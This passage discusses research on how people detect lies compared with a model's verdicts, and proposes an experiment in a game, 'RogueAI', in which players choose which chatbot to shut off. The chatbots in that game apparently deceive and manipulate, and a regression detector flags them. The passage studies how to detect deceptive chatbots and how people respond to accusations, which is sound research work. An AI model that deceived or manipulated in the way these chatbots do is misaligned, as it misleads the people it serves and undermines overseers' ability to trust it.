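Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability to detect lies and don't like to accuse anyone. The first explanation has some support, because participants who thought they were better than the model differed more from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34). The second is plausible, but the researchers had not told participants of any consequences for the writers, so the reluctance would have to be general and not a fear of costing someone money.

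People may be quicker to accept an accusation against a chatbot than against a person, because a chatbot can't lose a bonus or its reputation among friends. They may also excuse the chatbot's apparent deception as a malfunction. Smith and colleagues' notes accusing a chatbot of manipulation were accurate, so they don't show how people would react to a false accusation.

Researchers could test this with RogueAI by showing players the regression's verdict before they choose which chatbot to shut off. Players who always accepted the verdict would be right in about 76% of games. If actual players did worse, the gap would show how much accuracy they lost by overruling it. The regression would sometimes flag the honest chatbot, so the experiment would also show how often people go along with a false accusation.
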